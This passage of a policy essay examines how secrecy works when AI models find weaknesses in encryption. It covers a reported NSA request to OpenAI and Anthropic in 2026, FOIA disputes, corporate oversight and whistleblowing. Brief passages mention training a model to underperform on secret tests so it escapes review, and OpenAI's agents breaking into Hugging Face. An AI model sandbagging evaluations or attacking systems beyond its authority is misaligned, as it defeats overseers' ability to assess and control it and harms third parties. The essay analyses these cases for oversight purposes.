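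Reporters soon found out. The agency replied that Meyer had acted on his own, and the Senate's intelligence committee later accepted this. So the letter was neither an order nor an official request, but people changed their behaviour because of it. Researchers at MIT stopped mailing copies of a paper on a new cipher until lawyers had looked into the matter. The vague legal warning frightened graduate students much more than professors with a university behind them. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend Hellman more easily than his students, so Hellman presented two papers that students had been due to give at a conference that October.

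The NSA did use its formal powers the next year. At its request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested in public, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then began giving interviews and speeches, which was unusual for an NSA director. He said published research could damage the agency's work. He wanted academics to cooperate and raised the possibility of legislation if they didn't.

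Funding could also give the state influence over research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the MIT cipher, that the NSA would like to pay for part of his research. He refused because he feared the agency might then classify his results.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Professional societies named most of its members, and the NSA's general counsel took part. Baum was one of its two chairmen and Davida was a member. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it, and authors could send it their papers before publishing. If the agency wanted changes or a delay, it would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director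 would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, so the author could still publish even if it sided with the NSA.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research harmed it, and that businesses and citizens needed good ciphers to protect data held on computers. He thought review would push able people into other fields, while researchers abroad would keep publishing. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. His colleagues shared that fear, but they supported voluntary review because they hoped cooperation would make a statute unnecessary.

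Both sides were therefore reacting to Inman's talk of legislation. This was fairly mild pressure, because a director who says he will ask Congress for a law is threatening a public argument that his opponents may win. Compulsory review never came, so Davida's fear proved wrong in that respect. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme. The agency objected to only a few papers, and the practice gradually lapsed.

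Unlike the rules of Breit's committee, those of the 1981 scheme were public, and they came close to Thompson's second-order publicity. University researchers could also refuse without penalty. An employer, however, could agree on an employee's behalf. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it and gave no reasons. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed, and its decision kept Merkle from publishing. Someone who had been asked to review the paper passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The government took no action against Gilmore, which suggests that the request had no legal force.

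### November and December 2026

By late 2026, AI models had become good enough at mathematics to search for weaknesses in encryption, the scrambling of data that protects messages and bank transfers. The main events took place over about three weeks, and the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November | OpenAI's research chief tells staff not to use its AI on problems that could break encryption | A news site saw the message; OpenAI has not confirmed it |
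| Some weeks before 3 December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research | Unnamed sources; nobody involved has confirmed or denied it |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, which outside cryptographers and the government had seen in draft | Anthropic's own statement |
| 2 December | Three government bodies announce that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses in some encryption | Official statements |
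| 2 December | An official says the NSA's warning concerns a discovery other than the one Anthropic published | One unnamed official |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies back the government's advice to upgrade | Joint company statement |

The Information, which saw the OpenAI message, reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* says he limited the company's research on the subject to people who needed to know. Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, which draws on news agencies, describes a wider ban covering mathematical and algorithmic problems, so the scope of the instruction is uncertain. Either version is a case of contractual secrecy, because a manager told employees what not to work on and needed nobody's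 permission to do it.

The New York Times reported the NSA's request on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. Faisal describes this as the claim of a single newspaper. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, writes that the Financial Times reported the same thing, and also that OpenAI had already sealed off its research internally. If that is right, OpenAI had already done part of what the NSA asked. As of 4 December, nobody had said publicly whether either company agreed.

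Lausson (2026) writes in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* that the NSA apparently wanted the research to continue, but only with its involvement. That matters because the agency can either get a flaw in encryption repaired or keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. According to Cornelißen, the agency has also spent months testing encryption standards with AI and hasn't shared the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it intends to repair or exploit any flaws the small team might find.

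Anthropic went ahead and published its papers on 30 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack has no practical consequences for systems in use, but it lowered the company's long-term confidence in part of the mathematics behind them. Anthropic said it was publishing so that others could test the work and design stronger standards. The publication doesn't show that the company rejected the NSA's request, because the government had seen the drafts and, by Cornelißen's account, the request wasn't about these papers.

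Some of the outside cryptographers who saw the drafts belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers. The group agreed that the attack was wildly impractical, although it expected improvements. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the group became public on Sunday 29 November, when an Anthropic engineer linked to its website without explaining what it was for. A well-known computer scientist had already written about a coming breakthrough, and people speculated that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Some experts blamed the panic on the lack of information.

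NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that word of the finding had spread among specialists after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, who saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long. A company might answer that it needed outside experts to confirm the result was harmless. That justifies some delay, but perhaps not silence about the review itself.

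On 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the agency that protects the country's infrastructure said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though they may be consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. The officials did not name the companies or the systems.

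Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, thought it unclear whether the officials meant Anthropic's papers. They also noted that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had broken them. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a US official who wouldn't tell the Wall Street Journal who had made it. Faisal cites two anonymous people who told the Financial Times that the private findings did not compromise one of the main methods protecting websites and online banking.

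This warning left out the technical details, but people could still act on it to some extent. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes from the episode that organisations should be able to replace any one method quickly rather than trust it. They can follow that advice without knowing the secret. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also recommended upgrading soon, though they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the statements would give little help to a hospital with a limited budget trying to decide which systems to replace first.

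Some companies knew more. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the advice. In Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, one of the signatories, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He called it a big deal and said he couldn't give all the details yet.

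Only the managers of two companies could agree to the NSA's request or refuse it. Their researchers could argue or resign, and the people whose data the encryption protects didn't know about the request. The review group examined what Anthropic chose to show it. Nobody outside the companies and the government is known to have examined the private discoveries or the decision to keep them private.

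### When a request becomes coercion

Consent given under threat counts for little, and American courts have tried to define when an official's request amounts to a threat. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which oversees insurers. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she had privately told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

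The test is whether the official's conduct, taken in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether she has power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. An official can make such a threat without having the power to ban the speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), on which the Court relied, a Rhode Island commission could only send book distributors lists of objectionable books and remind them that it recommended prosecutions. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Court ruled against the commission.

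Little of this can be checked for the NSA's reported request. Nobody has published its wording, and none of the accounts mentions a threat. The agency has no general power to forbid private research on encryption. It is also uncertain how far the First Amendment would apply. A request not to publish a finding plainly concerns speech, but a judge might treat a request not to run a model on certain problems as a limit on conduct.

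The context is more troubling because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had punished Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing a different demand. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum to let the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful uses" (Metz, 2026, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*). Anthropic objected to two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Gizmodo, *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*). In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of defence work. Officials have rarely applied that label to an American firm.

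The NSA reportedly went on using an Anthropic model despite the blacklist. Reuters relayed this in *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not verify it. If the report is right, it is hard to believe that the department considered the company's products a serious danger. It more likely wanted to make an example of the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under another statute, while it considered the company's challenge. Neither court had given a final judgment by the end of April.

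The dispute was about how the military may use AI, not about secrecy. It still affects how a company reads a later request from the same department, and two events in June suggest a similar effect. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources who say the administration asked Anthropic to fix a problem with a model and temporarily disable it, then imposed its restrictions after the company refused. Later that month, when OpenAI could already see what had happened to Anthropic, the White House asked it to release its next model only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

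None of this proves that the NSA coerced anyone in November. The companies may have agreed gladly, and OpenAI seems to have been worried before anyone asked. If a breakthrough could expose the world's bank transfers, a sensible manager would want to handle it carefully and would welcome help from an agency that knows which systems matter most. But a government that has recently punished a company for refusing can make a polite request without mentioning consequences, because companies already know what they might be. The *Vullo* test allows for this kind of pressure in principle because it takes context into account, but the pressure would be hard to prove.

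Winning would not be easy either. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because they couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their injuries or was likely to cause more. A researcher whose employer shelves her paper after a call from the NSA would face the same difficulty, since the employer might have shelved it anyway.

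### What a request gains and what it leaves out

The best argument for asking is speed. The Public Cryptography Study Group took about a year to agree on a trial of voluntary review, and Congress would need longer to pass a statute. An agency can, within a day, ask two companies to stop. If the agency is wrong, it can withdraw the request just as quickly, whereas legislatures seldom repeal a power they have given an agency.

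When the state asks, it can also draw on what each side knows. Breit's reviewers understood fission better than any official who might have written a rule about it in 1940. The AI companies know what their models can do, and the NSA knows which encryption protects military systems. An order written without the companies' help might have stopped harmless mathematics while missing the dangerous part. Keeping the work within a small team may also make it harder to steal. CBS News observes that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hackers, so their unpublished methods of attack could be stolen too.

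A request needs the company's consent, so the company can bargain, for instance by agreeing to pause new experiments but insisting on publishing finished work. Officials can also learn from a refusal, as Szilard learned from Joliot's that the secret was already getting out. I think the need for consent gives a request a real advantage over an order, provided that refusing is safe.

But a request gives critics no order to challenge. A company that agrees to a pause can't appeal or claim compensation the way an inventor under a patent secrecy order can, and there may be no date on which anyone has to decide whether the pause is still needed. Journalists revealed the NSA's request only because people who knew about it talked. Otherwise, citizens wouldn't have known that the agency was trying to direct private research, and the arrangement would have been what Pozen calls a deep secret. Officials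 can, however, ask for silence under published rules, as the 1981 scheme showed.

A request also reaches only the people officials think to ask. Free Press Journal mentions that researchers elsewhere can download models OpenAI has released and run them on their own computers, and that someone who finds a flaw this way may report it privately or post it publicly. A request may miss the people best placed to strengthen encryption. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that companies with the best models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because codes earn trust by surviving such attacks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group urged AI companies to work with the wider community of cryptographers. A small team coordinating with the NSA would leave those cryptographers out unless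 it brought them in.

Employees are in the weakest position. Suppose the NSA asks an AI company not to discuss the attack on water treatment plants, and the company agrees. The request places no legal duty on the researcher who found it, but her nondisclosure agreement does, because the company can now treat even the warning as confidential. If she speaks, her employer can sue her over a private contract, and the agency doesn't have to appear in court. To argue that the state silenced her, she would have to prove what an official said to her managers in a conversation she wasn't part of.

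## What can outsiders check under each kind of secrecy?

The NSA might test a company's model, find that it can attack water treatment plants, and classify the report. The company's own staff might find the same thing and mark their report confidential. An outsider who suspects that either report exists will want to know who may read it, who must justify the secrecy, who can order its release and when the secrecy ends. Statutes and a presidential order settle most of these matters for the NSA's report. The company mostly decides them for its own report, though several recent laws limit its choice.

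### Who may read a classified report

Officials need a clearance and a work-related reason to read the NSA's report, but members of Congress need no clearance because they hold elected office. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. A committee can subpoena records it doesn't receive, but the majority party normally controls subpoenas. If officials still refuse, the committee has to go to court or threaten their budget, and both take time.

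Committees have sometimes used these powers well. Staff of the Senate's intelligence committee worked through more than six million pages of CIA records on secret prisons and interrogation. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted the agency's claims about how useful its methods were. The CIA's inspector general confirmed that, while the staff were working, agency employees had improperly accessed files on the computers the staff used. The full report is more than ten times as long as the summary and remains classified.

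But a member of Congress who learns a secret usually can't share it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he couldn't tell the public. People found out three months later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Senate rules let the intelligence committee seek a vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, but as far as outsiders know, the Senate has never held such a vote.

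Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* notes that President Trump told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work. This makes Congress's inquiries harder, and it presumably applies to AI companies with defence contracts. However, Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which will give the president's opponents the subpoena power.

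An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress, and may read almost everything the agency holds. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Outsiders could hardly have found them, because the applications were classified. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

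### Asking for the records

Anyone, including a foreigner, may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond, though it often takes months or years. It may withhold only what fits one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. If part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

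A requester who gets nothing can sue. The agency then usually has to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision to classify a record. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Gerald Ford's veto, so that a judge can read the record in private and decide whether officials classified it properly.

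Judges seldom overrule agencies that refuse to release records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Paul Verkuil, a scholar of administrative law, found in 2002 that federal trial courts ruled against the agency in only about 10% of FOIA cases during the 1990s, although the statute requires them to decide the matter afresh. His figure leaves out records that agencies release once someone sues. Officials can also lose the right to withhold a record by discussing its contents in public. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of much of a Justice Department memo on using a drone to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, because officials had already explained the same reasoning publicly.

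A court can also stop records from disappearing before anyone has read them. Three watchdog groups have sued over the closed meetings of Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology that Elon Musk helps lead. On 23 November 2026 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's emails, drafts and recordings, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order doesn't make the records public, and the lawsuit continues.

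FOIA doesn't apply to private companies, so a requester couldn't use it to get the company's report from the company's own files. She could ask for the NSA's report on water plants, or for a copy of the company's report if the company had given one to an agency.

### Overclassification and the 25-year limit

Officials have admitted for decades that they classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classification decisions might be unnecessary. William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, thought the share might be higher.

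Those estimates came from experience, but Leonard's office produced firmer evidence in 2006 by auditing a sample of 1,353 records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives on security grounds. About 64% contained information that met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. Many of these records were decades old, so the audit is weak evidence of how carefully officials classify new research.

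Anyone may also ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release, and may appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from several departments, though appeals can take years. By the mid-2010s the panel had released additional information from roughly 70% of the documents it had ruled on. It overrules agencies far more often than judges do, perhaps because its members know the subject and have clearances. But people tend to appeal over old documents that they have good reason to think are harmless, so the 70% figure doesn't show how many classified documents in general should be public.

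Classification is also supposed to end. The official who classifies something must choose a date or event for declassifying it, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Historically valuable records lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption.

Secrecy can still outlast most of the people it affected. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report, although no judge had read it. The daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and said little about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that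 details about the aircraft could have seemed sensitive when the Air Force withheld the report.

A 25-year limit on secrecy is too long for AI research. Water plant operators need the NSA's warning during the months before someone repairs the flaw, and by 2051 it will interest only historians.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

Executive Order 14409 set up the classified tests of models' hacking skills. It lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order, as printed in the Federal Register, creates no legally enforceable rights against the government, so a company or citizen can't sue merely because officials ignored it.

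Keeping the tests secret makes some sense. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to escape review. An attacker could learn from them which skills the NSA considers most dangerous.

The order does not classify the voluntary framework for early access. The framework also covers how companies and officials choose "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get to use a model before its release. On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official added that the administration wasn't going to broadcast information to everyone "just because things are unclassified".

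*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Companies had earlier sent back edits to a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, so they now rely largely on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents, and people who knew its contents said it left unclear who would review the models. Companies that officials didn't brief know even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that they may not volunteer for review.

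The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That argument is stronger for the tests than for the procedure, because an attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for review or who hears its complaint. The administration withholds the procedure too, so it falls short of second-order publicity.

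Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of these models in a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### Thirty records, none released

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of participants and the legal basis for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and the government share information about software flaws. The group received no records and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules, though selected companies had. The group said it wasn't seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

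In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on behalf of all four agencies that they would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The details come from a little-known news site, Bot Mutiny, whose *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its Vaughn index.

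The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the office withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, withheld under Exemption 5. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The office withheld those under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, saying the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

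The official's August remark is consistent with some of these claims. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers certain internal advice and presidential communications. Neither depends on classification, so the White House could call the framework unclassified and still refuse to release it. But it can't also rely on Exemption 1 unless someone has classified at least part of the document.

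Officials may have classified the framework after 3 August. President Obama's order on classification lets them do this even after someone has requested a record, if they review the record individually and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. The framework may instead contain a classified passage, such as the threshold for covered models. FOIA would then require the office to release whatever it could separate from that passage, but the office claims it can't separate anything. Or the official may have been speaking loosely, since the remark was about "things" in general. A judge could settle much of this by checking the framework's markings, which should show who classified it and on what grounds.

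The claim of classification is harder to believe because officials had sent a draft of the framework to companies for comment, and nobody has reported that all its readers had clearances. But the ban on photographs suggests that officials considered the final version sensitive from the start.

The other exemptions can also be challenged. For Exemption 3, the office relies on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information that mainly protects technical details about threats and defences. A procedure that officials wrote doesn't obviously qualify. Exemption 5 protects discussion within the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department in pursuit of their own interests. The same reasoning might apply to papers from AI companies, which have an interest in how the government reviews them.

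The Court had also held in 1975 that agencies can't use the exemption to hide the rules they actually apply, which lawyers call working law. In 2013 a federal judge relied on similar reasoning when she ordered the release of an unclassified Obama directive on foreign development and criticised governing by "secret law". The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, because nobody has to follow it. Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that the government also claimed presidential privilege in November, to withhold an attorney general's memo on accepting a jet from Qatar. But that memo was advice to the president, while the framework is a finished document that officials have shown to companies.

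Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, is easier to defend because companies normally keep their customer lists private. But the names would let outsiders check whether officials had favoured particular firms, which is one of the suspicions behind the lawsuit.

Outsiders have learned a little from the lawsuit, including the framework's title, length and date. They also know that the only record the government cited on its legal authority was a draft from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the order, and that the index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the exemptions. If the judge rejects the claim under Exemption 1, the government can still win on another exemption.

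### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department's testing centre used to publish some information about what AI models could do, such as a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it later stopped publishing. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that this will let officials soften the centre's findings, while supporters think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

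An agency can stop publishing without classifying anything or giving a reason. A citizen can still request a particular evaluation under FOIA, but she has to know or guess that it exists and then wait.

### Who can check a company

The company's own report on water plants may have no outside readers. The company's directors can ask to see the report, but they depend on managers to tell them it exists. OpenAI's board had unusual power because a nonprofit controlled the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff and investors revolted, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner, a director who then left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

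Many American companies are registered in Delaware, where shareholders may inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained company records, including board minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let his suit against the directors go ahead. Companies can require shareholders to keep what they read confidential, and Delaware narrowed the right of inspection in 2025. Investors in an AI company may also prefer to keep quiet about a danger that would lower the value of their shares.

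Protect Democracy cites reports that two leading AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Public companies must disclose risks that matter to investors. But a company could satisfy that duty with a general statement that customers might misuse its models for cyberattacks, without mentioning water.

Lawsuits sometimes uncover more. In testimony made public in 2025 in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the board criticising chief executive Sam Altman. But a person needs a valid legal claim to demand documents this way, and judges often seal trade secrets. Members of the public have no claim until someone has harmed or directly threatened them, and they may not know whom to sue.

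Outside evaluators can understand a technical report better than most judges or investors. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. The public had two detailed accounts within about six weeks, while the government's framework stayed secret. But OpenAI had chosen the evaluators and could have refused them access. It also had less to gain from silence than a company usually would, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

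Contractual secrecy can last indefinitely. A nondisclosure agreement may have no end date, and a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it, as the recipe for Coca-Cola has for more than a century. Companies also don't have to send their old files to a national archive. A company may destroy its only copy of the report on water plants unless a law or lawsuit requires the company to keep it.

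### What companies must publish or report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

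Some of the information the law requires goes only to officials. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027.

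A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The company in the example could remove its method of attacking water plants, and might try to remove the mention of water too. Readers of the published version can't judge whether a redaction was honest, though the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

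A published framework gives outsiders something to compare a company's conduct with. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by having outside auditors check whether large developers follow their own safety plans. An auditor could read the full report on water plants, but what the public learned would still depend on how much of the audit the company had to publish.

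The EU AI Act relies mostly on private disclosure to regulators. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents. They must publish only a few things, such as a summary of the training data. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also agreed to publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary, with sensitive commercial details removed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, but its officials must protect trade secrets. European regulators can therefore act for people who have no vote in the United States by checking American companies that sell in Europe.

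At the end of September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord isn't legally binding, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

### Checks on paper and in practice

| Secrecy | Check | What exists on paper | What has worked |
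|---|---|---|---|
| State | Congressional committees | Briefings and subpoenas | The Senate published a summary on CIA interrogation, but the full report is still secret |
| State | Inspectors general | Access to almost all agency records | One exposed errors in secret wiretap applications |
| State | FOIA and the courts | A judge may read a record and order its release | A court released much of the drone memo; the AI framework remains secret |
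| State | Declassification appeals | A panel may overrule the agency | The panel released more from about 70% of the documents it decided, often slowly |
| State | Scheduled declassification | Usually release within 25 years | The *Reynolds* accident report emerged after about half a century |
| Contractual | Boards | Directors may demand information and dismiss managers | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but could not make it last |
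| Contractual | Investors | Shareholders may inspect some records | Blue Bell's records supported a lawsuit, after three deaths |
| Contractual | Courts | A party to a lawsuit may demand documents | Musk's lawsuit brought out testimony about OpenAI's board |
| Contractual | Outside evaluators | Mostly whatever access the company grants | METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents at its invitation |
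| Contractual | Published safety plans | California and, from 2027, New York require them, with redactions | A watchdog used OpenAI's plan to challenge a release, without a known ruling |
| Contractual | Private reports to regulators | California and the EU require them for serious incidents | Outsiders can't yet judge |
| Contractual | Independent audits | SB 315 and the voluntary White House accord | Too new to judge |

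## What can employees report under each kind of secrecy?

Most checks on the two reports about water plants work only if someone outside knows the report exists, and often only an employee can tell them. Suppose a safety researcher has read one of these reports and believes the secrecy hides a serious danger. If she works for the company, her managers are about to release the model with a safeguard she has seen fail. If she works for the NSA, officials have known about the attack for months without warning the plants, perhaps because they want to use it abroad. In either job she could tell her manager, someone with power over her manager, a regulator or legislator, or the press.

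### What thirteen AI employees asked for

A nondisclosure agreement doesn't stop the researcher from telling her manager, but he may have approved the release. She could then go to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, told some of its directors in a memo that the company guarded its models badly against foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the company told him it had fired him, rather than warned him, because of the memo. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking a planning document, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

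Sayidali and colleagues describe a later dispute of the same kind. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff conclude that objecting could put their jobs at risk.

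The thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously, wanted more than a route to their managers. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff had already earned.
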